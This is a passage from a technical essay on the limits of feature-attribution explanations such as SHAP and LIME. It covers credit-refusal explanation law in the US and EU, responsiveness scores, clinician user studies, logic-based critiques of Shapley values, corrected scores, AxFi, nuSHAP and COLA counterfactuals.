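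The proof generalises this example. However a model behaves within the range, changing its predictions outside the range can produce any score. With more features, the proof can use models that ignore all but one, and linearity then reduces the problem to a single feature. So for any two hypotheses, there are two models, one satisfying each hypothesis, with identical scores. If a test rejects the first hypothesis with probability h when given those scores, its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h, so the two can't add up to more than 1.

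### Where the theorem stops

Because the theorem concerns the worst case, one misleading pair of models is enough to prove it. It doesn't show how often training produces such models. An applicant who knew that the bank's model never assigns a higher risk to a higher income could rule out models B and C. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, which are too simple. Their scores do reveal the effect of changing a feature, because dividing a score by the feature's distance from its average gives the feature's weight.

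The theorem doesn't cover conditional scores when features are dependent. It assumes linearity, which rules out a nonzero score for a feature the model ignores, such as the postcode flag's conditional score. It doesn't cover the cancer research either, because the proof needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies an eligibility rule or doesn't. In such cases, a feature with a score of zero can still have an effect, as it did in one of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples.

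The location of the background data also matters. If the reference point in the income example had an income of £35,000, which is within the range, income would score 0.05 under model A and −0.05 under model B, so the applicant could tell the two models apart. This supports comparing people with counterfactuals close to them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how often scores mislead. They took models of the form axⁿ − x, drew a from a standard normal distribution, and explained the input x = 1. They state that the score and the model's slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models when the background average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. This is true if the background values average zero, but the proposition omits that condition. With n = 2 and a single reference point of 0.8, the average of x² is 0.64, yet the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

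They then tested real neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 inputs per network. One task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would give the higher output. The answer was "raise" if the feature's score exceeded a threshold. The other task was to use the size of the scores to find the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

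These experiments are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test for direction would fail even on a linear model. In the linear loan model, a higher income always lowers the risk, but the person who earned £20,000 had a positive score for income because they earned less than average. Under the test, that score would mean that a higher income raises the risk. The test would also be wrong for everyone else with a below-average income and right for everyone above the average, so it would do little better than guessing. The experiments therefore show that people shouldn't read a direction from the sign of a SHAP score, but not that the scores would be equally useless to someone who also considered how far the feature was from its average.

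Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. Suppose the question is whether a feature affects the output at all when it moves by up to δ. If the output changes by ε somewhere in that range and its slope never exceeds L, the output must differ from its starting level over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. The probability that n random queries detect this is

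1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries have a 92% chance of finding the change. If the largest change falls at the edge of the range, the stretch is half as wide, and it takes about a dozen queries to have the same chance.

The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations give a better than 90% chance of detecting a change of this size. That is still fewer than the roughly 100,000 needed to compute exact marginal scores with 100 reference points.

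### What lenders have to explain

Lenders in the United States have to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

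The commentary allows US lenders to choose reasons from a credit scoring system in several ways. They can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. If the system simply adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are Shapley values for a marginal value function, with the corresponding group of applicants as the background data. The choice of group can change which factors appear to matter. Neither method takes into account whether the applicant can change the factor.

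This duty still applied in December 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn some of its guidance. The bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about refusal notices, both withdrawn on May 12, 2025. One concerned complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate or too vague. The commentary still requires accurate reasons. The CFPB also amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

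In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a judgment of February 27, 2025, on what this means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the process used them, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It said it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

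That last suggestion describes a counterfactual, or something close to one, but the court did not require it. A company cannot refuse to answer just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a court or the supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling interprets an existing right and binds other national courts that face the same question.

The EU's AI Act adds another right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can require the organisation that used an AI system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law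 doesn't already provide it, so it adds little for an applicant entitled to the same explanation under data protection law.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already protected refused borrowers in December 2026. Credit assessment is an Annex III use, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The Act's amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets a general starting date of August 2, 2026, with no exception for Article 86. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards were late. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A borrower could argue that the right took effect in August 2026, and a bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

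### Reasons that applicants can't use

Lenders often use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they list. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether the listed features could actually help people get a loan. They also proposed scoring each feature by how often changing it alone would reverse the refusal:

μⱼ(x) = (number of points in Rⱼ that the model accepts) / (number of points in Rⱼ),

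where Rⱼ is the set of inputs that applicant x can reach by changing feature j. If nothing is reachable, the score is 0. Rules about what people can change determine the reachable inputs. For example, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and adding years to an account's history also makes its owner older.

Their example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor.

| Feature | Reachable values | Values the model accepts | Responsiveness score |
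|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | yes | yes | 1 |
| Age | none | none | 0 |

Any applicant in this position who finds a guarantor gets the loan. Paying off one loan or all three also works, but paying off two does not.

Cheon and colleagues describe their scores as upper bounds, since a real person may face limits that the rules don't include. But such limits can also raise a score, as their own example shows. If the applicant can afford to pay off only one loan, the only reachable value is 2, which the model accepts, and the score rises from 2/3 to 1. Added limits can't raise a score of zero, because removing options can't create a successful one.

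Responsiveness scores take the threshold into account, unlike SHAP scores for the predicted risk. In the loan example with debt and missed payments, the applicant can clear only the debt. At a threshold of 0.5, debt has a responsiveness score of 1 and missed payments score 0. At a threshold of 0.25, both score 0, because the risk after clearing the debt is still 0.3.

The researchers compared the methods on three credit datasets. They converted the features to a few discrete values so they could check every possible change to a single feature. Each explanation listed up to four features, in line with the US advice. In the HELOC data, a logistic regression refused 56.1% of people. Of those, 41.0% could reverse the refusal by changing one feature and 36.8% had to change at least two. The remaining 22.2% couldn't reverse it at all. For example, a model might refuse everyone aged 60 or over,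 however much they save.

For 77.3% of the people refused credit, SHAP listed no feature that could reverse the decision on its own, and LIME listed none for 92.7%. Much of this was unavoidable, because 59.0% of all those refused had no such feature. Among the 41.0% who did have one, SHAP listed no such feature for about 45%, and LIME listed none for 82%.

The researchers also tried "action-aware" versions of both methods, which drop any feature that people can't change from the list by giving it a score of zero. The table shows the share of refused applicants for whom each method listed at least one feature that could reverse the decision on its own, again for logistic regression.

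| Dataset | Highest possible | SHAP | Action-aware SHAP | LIME | Action-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% | 8.3% | 40.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% | 34.5% | 44.0% |

Removing unchangeable features helped most on German Credit, where people could change only 9 of the 36 features. On HELOC, 70.3% of SHAP explanations and 76.8% of LIME explanations still had no useful feature after the removal. A feature that people can change may still not affect the decision enough. Almost every action-aware SHAP explanation on HELOC also contained at least one feature that could not reverse the decision on its own.

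Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only features that could change the outcome, but the method guarantees this, so it isn't an independent test. The method also left 59.0% of the refused HELOC applicants with no explanation. Cheon and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a list of reasons can mislead someone who has no way to change the outcome. But US lenders have to give reasons to everyone they refuse. A responsive feature also may not be a principal reason for the refusal, so a lender would need to list responsive features and principal reasons separately.

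People often need to know how to change a feature as well as which one to change. In a further test, the researchers left the continuous features of Give Me Some Credit unchanged and trained an XGBoost model, which refused 23,459 people. SHAP listed monthly income as a reason in 48.1% of the explanations. Changing income alone could reverse the refusal in 20.6% of those cases, but in 10.7% the person would have to earn less. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. A US notice that gave "monthly income" as the reason would meet the commentary's standard for detail, yet the applicant would almost certainly try to earn more. Responsiveness scores have the same weakness because they give the proportion of changes that work without identifying those changes.

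Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP and LIME listed even one feature that met three conditions: changing it alone could reverse the decision, any change beyond some threshold would also work, and the change had to be in the direction most people would expect. No explanation consisted entirely of such features. The model is part of the problem, because it sometimes rewards lower incomes, which a lender probably doesn't want. A lender could train its model so that more income never counts against an applicant, which would remove this problem for any explanation method.

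Testing single changes also can't help the 36.8% of refused HELOC applicants who had to change several features at once. A SHAP list might contain the right combination for one of these people and still count as a failure in this study. Testing combinations takes more work, because the 31 features that people could change form 465 pairs, each with many possible values. The counterfactual searches developed by Wachter and colleagues, among others, consider such combinations from the start.

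### Experiments with people

Neither these results nor the 2017 user studies involved anyone using an explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives one value that would change the prediction, such as an income of £45,000, and an interval counterfactual gives a range of such values.

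Only the interval counterfactuals significantly improved participants' understanding of the model compared with no explanation. The same was true of demonstrated trust, which the researchers measured by showing participants one case at a time. The scores and point counterfactuals may still have helped, since an experiment can miss a small effect. The significant differences were with the group that had no explanation, so they don't establish that intervals are better than points.

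Ranges might help because a point counterfactual can mislead. In the Give Me Some Credit test, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have accepted them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and accepted them again at anything below 50.4%. Someone given only the point counterfactual of 66% would naturally assume that 55% was even better.

People also don't always want the closest counterfactual. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 online workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers then gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days. They used the results to build a model of how people choose among counterfactuals, which predicted the preferred option with 84.37% accuracy. They conclude that the burden of a change should be measured for each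 person individually, which agrees with the objection that no measure of distance is neutral. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may prefer a plan they would later fail to carry out.

Unlike a refused borrower, who wants to change the outcome, a doctor wants to know when to trust a prediction. Trust helps only if it is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 healthcare professionals who made breast cancer decisions online with different levels of explanation. When the system displayed high confidence in its advice, the participants trusted it more but relied on it too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer. These effects came from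 the confidence figures, so they reveal little about feature scores, but they show that information meant to help clinicians judge a prediction can make their decisions worse.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), nine senior and seven junior clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics worked both with and without an AI system that explained its predictions. With the system, they were significantly more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.018) but not significantly more accurate. They rated their trust in the system at 5.18 out of 7. The experiment compared the whole system with no system, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is not obviously an improvement, although clinicians whose diagnoses were already correct might benefit from hesitating less.

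Other experiments found benefits for some users. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which radiologists received either explanations based on the features of the specific case or general explanations based on typical cases. The case-specific explanations made them more accurate and more willing to accept the AI's advice. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts saw no significant benefit. This fits the results from the computer science students, who became better at predicting a simple model they had never seen.

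Clinicians seem to like SHAP. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians each reviewed three patient cases and rated the explanations out of 5. SHAP plots of the most important features across all patients averaged 4.5, counterfactual statements 4.2, and LIME explanations of individual cases 3.1. The top-rated plots didn't explain any individual patient's prediction. Ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring decisions, because Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and follow it anyway.

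One counterfactual statement in the study was that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%. A clinician praised such statements as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". But a counterfactual shows how the model's prediction would change if someone entered a different cholesterol level. No explanation of the model can show whether treatment would lower the patient's actual risk by the same amount, because that is a causal question about the patient.

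## Small models on which exact scores mislead, from 2023

The impossibility theorem requires continuous features. Another line of criticism uses models with a few yes-or-no features, small enough to work out by hand. It began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), which tested how well the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. On six small benchmarks, the software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva also concluded that the exact values themselves were flawed.

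### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Their standard of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if at least one minimal sufficient set contains it, and irrelevant otherwise.

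In the loan example, a bank with a threshold of 0.5 rejects only (1,1), so debt and missed payments together form the only minimal sufficient set for the applicant's rejection. At a threshold of 0.25, either problem guarantees a rejection, so each is a minimal sufficient set on its own. Both features are relevant at both thresholds.

Counterfactuals lead to the same definition of relevance. A set of features is a minimal set of changes if changing their values can alter the prediction and no smaller part of the set would do. Each such set must include a feature from every sufficient set, because otherwise that sufficient set would stay fixed and guarantee the old prediction. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one of these minimal sets, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

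Huang and Marques-Silva require irrelevant features to score 0 and relevant features to have nonzero scores. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states the underlying premise that a feature should get no importance if no method of selecting features for an explanation can pick it. The critics call a score "misleading" when it violates this requirement, so their criticism depends heavily on the premise.

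### A tree with two features

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a two-feature regression tree. Its output is 1 when feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1,1).

Fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, but fixing feature 2 doesn't, so only feature 1 is relevant. Changing feature 1 alone moves the output to 3/2, while changing feature 2 alone leaves it at 1.

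| Features present | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Feature 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if it joins first and lowers it by 1/4 if it joins second. Each order has weight 1/2, so the contributions of +1/8 and −1/8 cancel and the score is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is 1/4.

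The two features are independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree, and the calculation is exact. Switching value functions or using a better algorithm would therefore not change the scores. To raise the output, Rathi's pipeline changes features with negative scores. No feature here has a negative score, so the pipeline would change nothing, even though changing feature 1 would raise the output.

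### Larger functions and smooth ones

The same failures occur in functions that return only 0 or 1, where the output is itself the decision. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' first example, by contrast, the scores explained an output while the question was about a decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a function of four features that returns 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. For the input (1,1,1,1) it returns 0. Changing any one of the first three features changes the output to 1, while setting feature 4 to 0 keeps the output at 0 whatever the other features are. Yet feature 4 has the largest score, 0.17, and the others have −0.12 each.

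Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any larger number of features. To give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, they take two functions, where the second returns 1 whenever the first does and also in some other cases. They add a switch feature that selects the first function when it is 0 and the second when it is 1. They explain an input for which the switch is 1 and both functions return 0. Any set of features that keeps the second function at 0 also keeps the first at 0, so the switch is irrelevant. But setting it to 1 raises the average output, so it gets a positive score.

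The critics also answered the objection that real models don't jump between a few values. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Both features, x₁ and x₂, run from 0 to 2. With one choice of the model's adjustable constant, the output is as follows.

| | x₂ at most 1 | x₂ at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at most 1 | x₁ | 7x₁x₂ − 6x₁ − 7x₂ + 7 |
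| x₁ at least 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | −x₁x₂ + 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 |

All four formulas give 1 when x₁ is 1, so x₂ is irrelevant for the input (1,1). The expected outputs are the same as the tree's, and so are the scores of 0 and 0.25. (The paper prints 0 and 1/2, which belong to a steeper version of the model.)

This example also shows a weakness in the critics' standard. Feature x₂ is irrelevant at (1,1) only because x₁ has exactly the value at which x₂ has no effect. If x₁ is 0.9, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. If x₁ were a person's income, which might turn out slightly different, that person would want to know about x₂.

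### How often it happens

In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva tested all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features on all 16 inputs. They report how many functions fail for at least one input. Dividing their count of failures by the 1,048,576 function-input pairs gives an upper limit on the share of pairs affected, since one pair can have several failures.

| Failure | Functions with at least one | Inputs affected, at most |
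|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.1% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 4.2% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% | 0.6% |

The share of functions affected overstates how common the problem is for any one prediction. Wrong rankings, which are more likely to mislead someone than a small stray score, affect at most about a tenth of the inputs. The general proofs provide little information about how often failures occur. For four features, they guarantee a minimum of no more than 256 functions with the most common failure, far fewer than the search found.

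Most functions in such a list look nothing like a trained model, so the decision trees that the two researchers trained on six benchmark datasets are better evidence. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1% of inputs on one dataset and for 25.0% to 59.4% on the other five. On the xd6 dataset, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant for 25.8% of inputs. But the most striking failure of the two-feature tree, a relevant feature scoring 0, didn't occur in any of the six trees.

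These rates are high, but the datasets are artificial. Each has six to ten yes-or-no features and an outcome that follows a logical rule, such as whether at least three of certain features are present. The test also gave every possible input equal weight, regardless of how likely it was to occur in practice. The rates don't measure how often a bank's model would rank features this way for its actual applicants.

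Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. That is reasonable for studies that took a score near zero as proof that a feature had no effect, but the evidence does not justify it for studies that used the scores in other ways.

### The reply that the scores compare with an average

A defender of SHAP can say that the scores have a different purpose, which is to explain why the tree's output is 1 when the average is 3/4. Feature 2 matters for that purpose because its value is informative about the output, which averages 5/4 when feature 2 is 1 and 1/4 when it is 0. Janzing and colleagues defended unequal scores in much the same way in 2019.

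The critics point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a score of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction. The promise holds if "no influence" means that the feature has no effect on the model's output for any input. Feature 2 affects the tree's output, but only when feature 1 is 0. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a feature's influence on predictions for other inputs should count when explaining the prediction for this one.

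The reply works less well for feature 1, whose score of 0 suggests that it doesn't matter. Merrick and Taly's result implies that each score is the average of the scores from the four possible reference points.

| Reference point | Its output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

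Feature 1 has an effect in both comparisons where the outputs differ, but in opposite directions. If the counterfactual (0,1) is the only reference point, features 1 and 2 get scores of −1/2 and 0, and the problem disappears. If the reference point is (0,0), the irrelevant feature gets the higher score, so using a counterfactual isn't enough to avoid the problem. The change to feature 2 in (0,0) is needless because the output still differs from 1 when feature 2 is restored to 1.

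But whether that change is needless depends on the foil. The critics count any change in the output, whether it rises or falls. For someone who wants an output below 1, the only counterfactual is (0,0), which requires changing both features. Fixing either feature at 1 is then enough to keep the output from falling, so both features are relevant, and feature 2's score of 1 against (0,0) no longer looks like a mistake.

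Other defences appear in the critics' own papers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the objection that counterexamples should come from complex models used in practice, replying that computing exact Shapley values for such models is unrealistic. VeriSHAP has since weakened that reply for networks with up to about 25 features. Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by its "demonstrated effectiveness" in leading journals. They rightly reply that popularity can't establish rigor, but their counterexamples don't show how much harm the method does. The critique had a mixed reception from its first reviewers. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and its authors recommend that readers look at the public reviews.

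### Corrected scores

At first the critics suspected Shapley's rule itself. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the scores mislead because they count coalitions that an explanation shouldn't consider. By 2025 the critics blamed only the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps Shapley's formula and proposes a new definition of the scores that avoids the known failures. In the version that later papers use, a coalition's payoff is

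v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

For the tree, feature 1 is worth 1 alone, feature 2 is worth 0 alone, and the two together are worth 1. Feature 1 therefore scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

This works in general because adding a feature can make a set sufficient but never insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel. A relevant feature gets a positive score because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set, while an irrelevant feature completes none and gets 0. In each order of adding features, exactly one feature makes the set sufficient. A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which it does this. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power the same way in 1954, by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

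The new payoff also corrects the scores in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' example, where changing any one of three features could reverse the decision, yet the third scored 0. Only all three features together are sufficient for the decision, so each now scores 1/3.

The corrected scores show which features matter to the decision, but not which combinations of them would reverse it. In the loan example, debt and missed payments still score 1/2 each whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.25.

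### What the correction gives up

The corrected scores add up to 1 rather than to the gap between the prediction and the average. If the tree's output of 3/2 became 1.001 or 1,000, the scores would still be 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues want the scores to be independent of the output's values, partly because many predictions are categories without a numerical scale. But a borrower whose interest rate depends on the predicted risk would not learn that debt added 0.45 and missed payments 0.35. The scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted in the applicant's favour.

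The corrected scores are also not additive across models. Debt has a corrected score of 1 in a model that returns 0.3D, and missed payments have a corrected score of 1 in a model that returns 0.2M. In the sum of these two models, debt and missed payments each score 1/2.

When the output is a number, the definition counts a prediction as changed only if it moves by more than a chosen tolerance. For our applicant, whose predicted risk is 0.9, the choice of tolerance can determine which feature gets the credit.

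| Tolerance | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At a tolerance of 0.55, debt alone guarantees a risk close enough to 0.9, because the risk with debt but no missed payments is 0.4. Missed payments alone don't guarantee this, because the risk with missed payments but no debt is 0.3.

### Computing sufficiency from a sample

In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a correction could be practical. Anyone with exact corrected scores could identify the relevant features by checking which scores are not zero. Identifying those features is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are quick to check) for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* reports that the scores it newly defines are tractable for some families of classifiers. A year later, Létoffé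 and colleagues said that no polynomial-time algorithm for the corrected scores existed yet.

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates the scores by sampling random orders of the features and recording which feature completes a sufficient set in each. The user chooses an error limit and the probability of exceeding it. The program treats a set as sufficient if, in a sample of inputs and their predictions, every input with a different prediction differs from the explained input on at least one feature in the set. With m features and n inputs, this test takes at most about m × n steps and needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

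The guarantee then applies to the sample but not the model. Suppose the sample is the bank's own records, where the postcode flag always equals debt, and the bank rejects our applicant at a threshold of 0.5. In those records, missed payments together with either debt or the flag are sufficient for a rejection. Missed payments score 2/3, and debt and the flag score 1/6 each. The flag gets the same score as debt even though the model ignores it and the method is meant to give irrelevant features a score of zero. Choosing a sample therefore raises the same issue as the older dispute between marginal and conditional value functions.

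Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 20 images of digits and 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets. They gave nuSHAP the samples that SHAP had drawn. They measured the overlap between the two feature rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 that depends mostly on the top three features. The table shows five of the datasets, with two overlap values where ranking SHAP scores with or without their signs changed the result.

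| Data | Features | Average overlap | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Connect 4 | 42 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Coil 2000 | 85 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The paper's conclusion that the two rankings have essentially no correlation is too strong for the iris data, but it describes the larger datasets well. The disagreement doesn't show that SHAP was wrong, because the programs answer different questions and the experiment had no independent standard for a good explanation. The running times may make nuSHAP look faster than it is, because it started from samples that SHAP had already collected.

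### Counting the changes that a feature blocks

A payoff of 1 or 0 treats all insufficient sets alike, even if one of them leaves a single way to change the prediction and another leaves thousands. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, call this too coarse and propose a finer payoff. Their scores, named AxFi, start from the minimal sets of changes. Each set has a weight, which is the number of altered inputs that change the prediction by changing exactly those features. Fixing any one feature in a set blocks all of its altered inputs, so a coalition earns the weight of every set with which it shares a feature. Shapley's rule then divides each weight equally within its set:

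φⱼ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ/|Yᵢ|, summed over the minimal sets Yᵢ that contain feature j,

where n is the number of minimal sets and wᵢ is the weight of Yᵢ.

In their example with three features, the minimal sets are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, with weights 1, 4 and 2. Features 1, 2 and 3 score 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Any two features suffice for the prediction, so the coarser payoff would give each feature 1/3.

The weights include only maximally sparse counterfactuals, and the formula splits the credit for each one equally among the features it changes. Apart from the factor 1/n, this is the equal division that Albini, Sharma and colleagues matched with Shapley's rule in 2023. AxFi applies it to all such counterfactuals instead of a chosen few. On the two-feature tree, (0,0) is excluded and only (0,1) counts, so the scores are again 1 and 0. The weights do not reflect how plausible an altered input is, and the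 method assumes the features are independent.

Listing every minimal set is easy for a single decision tree but can take exponentially long for other models. For boosted trees trained on a dataset of vehicles, AxFi took an average of 493 seconds per explanation, even with weights estimated from 5,000 samples each, while SHAP took 0.001 seconds. AxFi was faster on single trees, taking 0.006 seconds on the Adult data while SHAP took 26 seconds, but only because the researchers had to use Kernel SHAP there instead of TreeSHAP.

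For one person in a dataset on reoffending, AxFi, SHAP and an older logic-based score ranked the same four features highest (age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property), but in different orders. The time the person had served scored almost nothing under SHAP, although it was relevant under the logic-based methods.

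## Removing needless changes and dividing the credit, from 2024

AxFi lists every minimal set of changes, but most counterfactual programs return one altered case, which often includes changes the person doesn't need to make. COLA ("counterfactuals with limited actions"), which You, Bian and Cao introduced in 2024, takes counterfactuals from any such program and uses Shapley scores to decide which changes to keep.

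### How COLA shortens a counterfactual

COLA works on a table with one row per person and one column per feature. The user sets a limit, C, on the number of cells that may change in the whole table. The method has five steps.

1. Run any counterfactual generator on the original rows.
2. Match the original rows with the counterfactual rows.
3. Score every feature in every original row, using the matched counterfactuals as reference points.
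4. Draw C cells at random, with probabilities proportional to the size of their scores.
5. Copy the matched counterfactual's values into those cells and leave all the others alone.

Some generators, such as DiCE, produce a counterfactual for each person, so the match is already known. Others produce a set of counterfactuals for a whole group without linking them to individuals. For these, COLA uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least work, like moving piles of earth into holes. Here the piles are the original rows, the holes are the counterfactuals, and the work of a move is the squared distance between the two rows.

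Suppose two refused applicants differ only in income, at £20,000 and £30,000, and the two counterfactuals have incomes of £32,000 and £42,000. Matching the lower earner with the lower counterfactual requires two raises of £12,000, whose squares, in thousands of pounds, sum to 12² + 12² = 288. The other matching requires raises of £22,000 and £2,000, whose squares sum to 22² + 2² = 488. Optimal transport minimises this sum, so it produces the first matching. The plan has to use every counterfactual, so it can match a person with a distant one even when a closer one exists. COLA's documentation page *Matching Policies* also lists nearest-neighbour matching, which doesn't have to use every counterfactual.

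The matching is a joint distribution, a table of weights that links each original row x to one or more counterfactuals X′. The value function for x is

v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X′ᵣ) | x] − E[f(X′)],

where S contains the features that are present and R the rest. The first average covers only the counterfactuals matched with x, according to their weights. The second covers all of them. It is the same for every coalition, so it has no effect on the scores. Counterfactual SHAP is the special case in which the generator itself supplies the counterfactuals for each x.

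In the loan example, suppose a generator returns (0,0) for the applicant and the user allows one change. With one person and one counterfactual, there is nothing to match, and the scores are 0.45 for debt and 0.35 for missed payments. COLA therefore picks debt with 56% probability and missed payments with 44%. If it picks debt, the result is (0,1), with a risk of 0.3, and the bank accepts. The bank would also accept (1,0), but the applicant can't undo a missed payment. You and colleagues say their software lets users exclude features that nobody can change.

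Step 4 ignores the signs of the scores, which can cause worse mistakes. In the linear loan model, someone who earns £20,000 and has missed three payments has a risk of 0.6. A counterfactual with an income of £15,000 and one missed payment has a risk of 0.45, which is low enough. Income gets a score of −0.05 and missed payments get 0.2. With one change allowed, COLA has a one-in-five chance of only lowering the person's income, which raises the risk to 0.65.

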